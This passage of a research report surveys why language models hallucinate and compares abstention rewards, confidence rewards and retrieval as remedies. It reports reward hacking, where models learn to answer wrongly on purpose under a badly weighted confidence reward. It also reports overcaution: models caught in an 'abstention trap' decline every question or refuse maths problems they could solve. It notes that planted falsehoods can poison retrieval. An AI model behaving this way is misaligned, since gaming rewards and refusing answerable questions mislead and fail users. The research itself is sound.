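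The two-line proof doesn't apply here, because a person can prefer an honest abstention to a bad guess. Mohsin and colleagues argue that people often prefer confident, fluent answers, and that the reward model inherits this preference. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites two studies to support the claim that reward models give lower scores to correct answers that express doubt, but doesn't test it. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) identifies the reward model as a likely cause of overconfidence and proposes correcting its scores.

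The best-known evidence of damage is GPT-4's loss of calibration on multiple-choice questions, mentioned near the start of this report. But OpenAI compared the model before and after all of post-training, so the result can't show which step caused the loss.

Other experiments disagree about whether RLHF was responsible:

- *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) reports that most of the damage came earlier, from instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. RLHF had little further effect.
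- *SuperHF* (2023) reports that RLHF made calibration worse, but that a different way of training on human feedback improved it. The calibration error was 0.0102 after RLHF and 0.0050 after the alternative.
- *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes an RLHF model that looked very poorly calibrated until the researchers adjusted its temperature, a setting that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. One adjustment largely fixed the problem on several tests.

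The temperature result suggests that RLHF exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information about which answers were likely to be right. The researchers called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive training might do damage that adjusting the temperature could not repair.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect some loss of calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) explains why learning to predict text should produce calibrated answers, and notes that the explanation doesn't extend to models trained by reinforcement learning. Those models could still be calibrated, but the theory doesn't predict that they will be.

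Worse calibration doesn't always mean more hallucination, however, because the singleton theorem also counts a model as miscalibrated if it replaces its guesses with "I don't know." A drop in abstention, as in the experiments on right-or-wrong rewards, is more direct evidence of guessing.

Finished models do express some doubt, but not reliably enough to warn users. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models expressed doubt in 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their correct ones. Answers that expressed doubt were wrong 64% of the time, and the rest were wrong 40% of the time. When a question left out necessary context, only 27 of 471 attempted answers mentioned the gap or stated an assumption about it.

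### Are leaderboards to blame?

Kalai and colleagues' survey shows which behaviour the tests reward, but not whether the tests caused that behaviour. The tests would have caused it only if developers responded to the scores by choosing training methods or model versions that produce more guessing.

Kalai and colleagues argue that this happens because developers use scores throughout their work, including when they select data and algorithms. This is plausible, and the consistency check shows how an accuracy score could lead a developer to reject a useful technique. The argument would have more direct support if the paper described a company that had two versions of a model and released the one that guessed more because it scored higher, but the paper describes no such case.

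The differences between companies are hard to explain by leaderboards alone, since all four companies faced the same public tests. In the four-model experiment, when no rubric was stated, Gemini 3 Pro abstained on about 1% of questions, Grok 4 on 4%, GPT-5 on 7% and Claude Opus 4.5 on 33%. These rates were calculated by subtracting the percentages of correct and wrong answers from 100%.

OpenAI's own models differ even more. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the questions, about nine times as often as the larger GPT-5. GPT-5 may abstain less partly because it can answer more questions correctly, but it also gave wrong answers to more than twice as many questions as GPT-5-mini. A developer can evidently release a model that abstains often, despite any pressure from leaderboards.

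A defender of the incentive argument can reply that leaderboards put companies that resist the incentive at a disadvantage. Claude Opus 4.5 trailed GPT-5 and Grok 4 by 12 points on ordinary accuracy. When the instructions told all the models to guess, its accuracy rose by nine points and the gap shrank to three or four. Most of the original gap therefore came from caution, which an accuracy leaderboard doesn't reward, rather than from a lack of knowledge. Anthropic released the model anyway, but another company might have decided differently.

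Kalai and colleagues make a more modest claim in OpenAI's summary of the research, conceding that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but arguing that they set the wrong incentives. Mohsin and colleagues also describe scoring as amplifying an existing tendency. A base model already invents facts because it is trained to predict the next word, and the question is whether scoring explains why later training doesn't remove more of these inventions.

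A company also chooses its own training rewards, so it can add unanswerable questions or deduct points for errors during training without waiting for leaderboards to change. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that developers train for what they measure and that few measure calibration. If that is right, changing the tests would help mainly by changing what developers reward in training.

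### Objections to penalties and open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state how sure they want a model to be before it answers. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt mentions a penalty but continue to guess in ordinary conversation. Developers could reduce this risk by putting a confidence threshold in the hidden instructions an assistant receives before each conversation, or by also testing models on questions with no stated penalty. For those questions, someone would have to judge how harmful each kind of error is.

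That judgement is difficult. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, gives the example of a wrong birthday, which may be harmless in conversation but dangerous if a hospital uses it to confirm a patient's treatment. Kalai and colleagues argue that a test doesn't need the ideal penalty. If the instructions state the penalty, the grading is objective even when the number is arbitrary, and testing with several penalties shows whether a model can adjust to each one.

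Heavy penalties could also produce models that abstain too often. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested a model that developers had fine-tuned to abstain when documents didn't support an answer. Its accuracy on answerable questions was 24.5%, compared with 57.9% for the model it was based on. This loss would lower a score that rewards correct answers and penalizes errors, but not one based only on hallucinations.

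Another objection is that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories. A useful answer might give the decade of an event when the model is unsure of the year, or ask what the user meant. Kalai and colleagues call their own three categories a "false trichotomy" but defend them as better than two. Tests that gave credit for appropriate hedging would better reflect what users need, but graders would have to decide how much doubt each phrase expresses.

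### Who penalises errors now

Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience in its broader Intelligence Index, so the test's penalty for wrong answers can lower a model's position on a general leaderboard. The test's instructions favour abstaining but don't state the size of the penalty, which makes the rubric only partly open.

In 2026, Anthropic used a net score that gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0 for an abstention, as described in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Kalai and colleagues cite. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports errors and abstentions separately on SimpleQA, so readers can calculate a penalised score, but it does not deduct points for errors. Google used SimpleQA accuracy as a headline figure when it announced Gemini 3 in 2025, although the test's creators had not intended accuracy to be used as one.

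Humanity's Last Exam ranks models by accuracy but also publishes a calibration error, based on each model's stated confidence. Most models had errors above 70% when Kalai and colleagues examined the benchmark. A model that got every question wrong would still have a calibration error of zero if it gave each answer 0% confidence, so the metric doesn't penalise false answers in themselves.

Both Anthropic's net score and the AA-Omniscience index use a penalty of one point, which sets the threshold at 50%. That is much higher than a threshold of zero, but it still rewards a model for giving an answer with a 45% chance of being wrong. Strong models can also score well despite many errors. In the four-model experiment, Gemini 3 Pro scored 43 at this penalty and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 7, although they had similar error rates of 28% and 30%.

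Since AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, some developers have released models that guess much less, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, as the incentive argument predicts. But GPT-5.6 Sol, released in the same period, guessed more than GPT-5, and the companies haven't disclosed whether the new scoring influenced any of these models.

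## What lowers the error rate if more data does not?

Developers can lower the error rate by training a model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong, or by letting it look facts up. Abstention training mostly turns wrong answers into "I don't know", while looking facts up mostly adds correct answers. When researchers combined the two in a small open model, its average error rate on four tests of factual questions fell from 53% to 19%, and its accuracy rose from 32% to 44%.

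### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning usually gives "I don't know" the same reward as a wrong answer, which discourages abstention. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. AA-Omniscience uses the same scoring, and in both, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above 50%.

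During training, the model writes several responses to each question, and any response that earns a reward above the group's average becomes more likely. Suppose three of four responses are wrong and one is an abstention. The average reward is −0.75, so the abstention becomes more likely. If two of the three wrong answers had been correct, the average would have been 0.25, and the abstention would have become less likely.

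Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, then tested it on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows its average results, with abstentions calculated from the other two columns.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 32% | 53% | 15% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| Three-level reward | 31% | 21% | 49% |
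| With retrieval, no extra training | 38% | 54% | 8% |
| With retrieval, right-or-wrong reward | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| With retrieval, three-level reward | 44% | 19% | 37% |

Without retrieval, the three-level reward cut wrong answers by about 33 percentage points and correct answers by only one. The right-or-wrong reward produced about six points more correct answers than the three-level reward, though some of those were presumably lucky guesses. The three-level reward lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy more, from 23% to 19%, while cutting its error rate from 61% to 13%.

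The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining, which changes how confident a model should be before it answers. These results are for Llama on the CRAG benchmark with retrieval.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

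Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 eliminated about seven wrong answers for every correct one. Raising it again, to 0.5, eliminated more correct answers than wrong ones. That could still be worthwhile where errors do serious harm.

#### Models that learn to decline everything

A three-level reward can also teach a model to decline every question. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that many groups of responses early in training contained only errors and abstentions. Training favours the abstentions in these groups, and in some runs the model soon stopped answering altogether. All its responses then earned the same reward, so it had nothing more to learn from. The researchers call this the "abstention trap".

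Their own method rewards an abstention only if none of the model's responses to that question is correct. If at least one is correct, abstaining is penalized as much as an error. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use the right-or-wrong reward so that the model keeps attempting answers.

Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and was also tested on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Each table cell gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

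| Training | Natural Questions | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 / 55 / 6 | 56 / 44 / 0 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56 / 44 / 0 | 66 / 34 / 0 |
| Three-level reward | 35 / 12 / 54 | 39 / 4 / 57 |
| KARL | 43 / 17 / 41 | 58 / 10 / 33 |

KARL made far fewer errors than the untrained model and gave slightly more correct answers. On BioASQ, its rate of correct answers was about 19 points higher than the three-level reward's, and its rate of wrong answers was about six points higher. KARL's caution still left it with fewer correct answers than the right-or-wrong reward, by 14 points on Natural Questions and eight on BioASQ.

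The three-level reward lowered Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions by four points in Gao and colleagues' experiment, but barely lowered it in Wei and colleagues' experiment. The two groups used different training questions. Gao and colleagues' model also became more cautious, with an error rate of 12% compared with 31%, so it probably withheld more correct answers.

The order of training matters too. When Gao and colleagues used only the right-or-wrong reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining altogether. The second stage could not restore abstention because the model no longer produced any abstentions to reward.

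#### Slips in reasoning

A model can give a wrong answer even when it has the knowledge to answer correctly. *REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a model to judge its own reasoning before it gives a final answer. Like KARL, REIN rewards abstention only when every response to a question fails. REIN uses 16 responses per question.

The tests of REIN covered mathematics and common-sense reasoning, so the results are weak evidence about rare facts. Across four tests, the standard post-trained version of Qwen2.5 7B averaged 71% correct and 29% wrong. The version trained with REIN averaged about 71% correct and 19% wrong, and abstained on the rest. The paper's headline reduction of 58–72% is larger because it counts only wrong answers that the model had judged reliable.

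### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of abstaining, a model can give its best answer and state how likely it is to be right. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures how good such a statement is:

- Brier score = (q − a)²

Here q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract this score from the usual reward for a correct answer:

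- reward = a − (q − a)²

Suppose a model's best answer has a 40% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| 40% | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.09 |

The model's expected reward is highest when it states 40%. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states that probability, its expected reward is p², so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

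A badly designed confidence reward can teach a model to be wrong on purpose. If the reward were only the negative of the Brier score, a model could earn the maximum of 0 by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. The bonus for correctness prevents this, but only if the Brier score doesn't count for too much. If it counted double, an answer with a 40% chance of being right, given with 40% confidence, would earn 0.4 − 0.48 = −0.08 on average, which is worse than the absurd answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* proves that 1 is the highest safe weight for the Brier score, and shows that models can learn to give wrong answers on purpose on real datasets when the reward allows it.

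The same paper connects confidence rewards to tests that penalize errors. Damani and colleagues' reward is exactly a weighted average of the scores one answer would get under every possible confidence threshold t, with weight 2(1 − t). Each score treats the model as answering when its stated confidence is above t and abstaining otherwise. Training on this reward therefore in effect prepares a model for every penalty at once.

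Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
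|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63% | 0.37 | 54% | 0.46 |
| Confidence reward | 62% | 0.03 | 56% | 0.21 |

The confidence reward barely changed the number of wrong answers. On HotpotQA, the model was still wrong 38% of the time, but its stated confidence was usually close to its real chance of being right. This result comes closest to a model that never gives a false answer without a warning. On unfamiliar tests, including SimpleQA and TriviaQA, the stated confidence was off by 21 percentage points on average, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to two contradictory answers.

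Ideally, a user could also tell a model how sure to be before answering. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stated a random confidence threshold in each training question and set the penalty for errors to match. The model's rates of error and refusal hardly changed with the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a method for making models follow such instructions without a separate rule that uses their confidence to decide whether to answer.

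### Looking facts up

A retrieval system searches the web or a collection of documents for passages related to a question, and the model reads them before answering. One page can then be enough to answer a question about a rare fact, which a model might need to see hundreds of times in training to memorise. A correction to the page also takes effect without retraining.

Retrieval doesn't always reduce errors. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, it raised Llama's accuracy by about six points before any extra training, but the model's error rate also rose by one point because it abstained less often. Qwen2.5 7B benefited much more, with accuracy rising from 23% to 39% and errors falling from 61% to 47%.

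Retrieval helped least on MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts. Llama's accuracy rose only from 10.5% to 12.5%, while its error rate rose from 65% to 73%. These small models date from 2024, and the leading models of 2026 probably use search results much better.

#### Missing and misread pages

A search can return pages about the right person that don't mention the needed fact. A model that has learned always to answer will then guess, and the pages make its guess look well supported. The three-level reward helps prevent such guessing. On a group of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer even with retrieval, Wei and colleagues' model abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong 15.5% of the time. Models trained only for accuracy were wrong on nearly all of them.

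Models also fail when they are given the right page, as in the Active Reading experiment, though the larger model there failed much less often.

Other mistakes do not come from missing facts. Hu and colleagues describe asking models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many recommend walking because the distance is short, although the car has to be there. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, with web search turned off, error rates ranged from 3.6% for a Gemini model to 36.4% for a DeepSeek model. Searching for more facts would probably not have helped with the car wash question, because the purpose of a car wash is common knowledge.

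#### Planted falsehoods

Retrieval also gives people who spread falsehoods a quicker way to reach users. A false page in a training corpus has no effect until a developer trains a model on it, and it then competes with every other mention of the subject. A search can return the same page as soon as the search engine has indexed it, alongside only the few others the model reads.

The Pravda network, with its millions of articles, could exploit this most easily on subjects that reliable outlets haven't covered. If it invents a scandal about a minor official, every page that mentions the scandal may be its own. Abstention training offers limited protection because a model that reads five pages that agree has an apparent reason to be confident.

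A developer can limit searches to trusted sites or rank those sites higher. But strict limits would also exclude the small sites that hold many rare facts, much as a strict filter on training text would remove those facts. A model could instead cite its sources and indicate when they all come from one publisher, so users can judge the claim.

### Does abstention only conceal missing knowledge?

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue in *PretrainRL* that teaching a model to say "I don't know" hides its hallucinations without fixing them. They blame pretraining, in which models learn common facts at the expense of rare ones, as in OpenAI's example of a model answering "Elvis Presley" when the correct answer was "Elvis Perkins."

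When a model's top answer is wrong, the right one may still be among its less probable answers. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, was tested on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects. Its top answer was correct for 13% of the questions, but the correct answer was among its 50 most probable for 32%.

Liu and colleagues try to correct this by continuing pretraining in a different way. They collect the wrong answers that the model favours for each type of question, then train it to prefer the correct answer to those wrong ones while also training it to predict the correct statement as ordinary text. Training on the preferences alone reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on PopQA to 10%, training on the correct statements alone raised it to 30%, and combining the two raised it to 38%. A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 19% to 63%.

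These gains are probably a poor guide to how well the method would work on other rare facts, because the models appear to have trained on the same PopQA questions used to test them. The experiment therefore shows that the method, like rewriting source text, can teach facts a developer has chosen, but someone still has to supply those facts. The smaller model also lost some general ability, with its score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks falling from 72% to 66%.

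Abstaining is better than guessing when a model doesn't know the answer, though Liu and colleagues are right that it adds no knowledge. A patient who asks about a drug dose and hears "I don't know" still has no answer, but knows to ask someone else. An invented dose is much more dangerous. Even the 14-billion-parameter model got 37% of the questions wrong after its extra training, so it needs some way to handle those questions.

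The objection also assumes that abstention training leaves a model's knowledge unchanged. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose by four points on Natural Questions and two on BioASQ, even though the researchers didn't train the model on any biomedical test set. The model probably became better at recalling what it had already stored. Developers could also use both approaches, teaching the model the facts their users need most and training it to decline when it still can't answer.

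### The price of caution

A company may worry that users will leave an assistant that often declines to answer, and none of these experiments measured whether they do. But abstention rates of 40% or 50% come from difficult tests and would not apply to every conversation. The KARL version of Llama abstained on 41% of Natural Questions, 24% of trivia questions, 9% of multiple-choice science questions and 1% of school mathematics problems. Retrieval further reduces the need to abstain, and a model that states its confidence can offer a tentative answer to users who want one.

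Another objection is that estimating uncertainty takes extra computation. Asking a model every question twice, as in the consistency check, roughly doubles the computation needed to answer. Damani and colleagues' model needed even more because it first analysed its own uncertainty. It wrote 249 tokens per HotpotQA answer, compared with 92 for the model trained only to be correct. When the researchers told it to skip the analysis, it wrote 113 tokens, about a quarter more than the other model. It kept most of the benefit, with a calibration error of 0.09 compared with the other model's 0.37.

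Most of the computation for abstention training happens only once. If a model wrote 16 responses of 250 tokens to each of 20,000 questions during this training, it would produce 80 million tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth of the text Meta used to pretrain Llama 3. Retrieval takes less computation to set up but adds some to every question. A model that reads 3,000 words of search results before writing a 100-word answer reads about 30 times as much text as it writes.

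The most serious practical problem is that a model may withhold answers it knows. *CalibraRL* (2026), a paper on abstention in retrieval systems, points out that a single wrong response doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. Training that treats every wrong answer as a lack of knowledge would teach a model to decline questions it could often answer.

An older method, which trains a model on examples of abstaining, can make it abstain on questions it could have answered. Wei and colleagues asked a model each training question 256 times, replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" if the model never got it right, and trained the model to imitate the resulting answers. After this training on factual questions, Llama abstained on 91% of school mathematics problems, and the share it solved fell from 83% to 2%. The version trained with the three-level reward solved 85%. Rewards seem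 to teach caution more selectively than examples do, but they can still lower accuracy. In Gao and colleagues' test of the three-level reward, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 23% to 12%.

### Where more data still helps

Abstention training also needs data, but it uses questions with known answers rather than trillions of tokens of general text. Some of the questions must be too hard for the model, because if it answers them all correctly, it can't learn when to abstain. Gao and colleagues report that easy training questions limit how much their method helps on difficult tasks. The questions don't have to cover every subject, though. KARL's 19,200 search queries were enough to reduce errors on biomedical questions from 44% to 10%.

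A developer who adds new text to a model should also repeat this training, because the set of questions the model can answer will have changed. Wei and colleagues tried labeling, before training, which questions the model could answer. Using these labels slightly worsened the balance of correct and wrong answers, and the researchers suggest that the labels had gone out of date as the model learned. Methods that check the model's current responses, such as KARL, avoid this problem.

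With retrieval, new data can help immediately. If a small museum publishes its catalogue online, a model that searches the web can use a single entry to answer a question about an obscure painter. A model relying on memory could not use that entry until its next training run.
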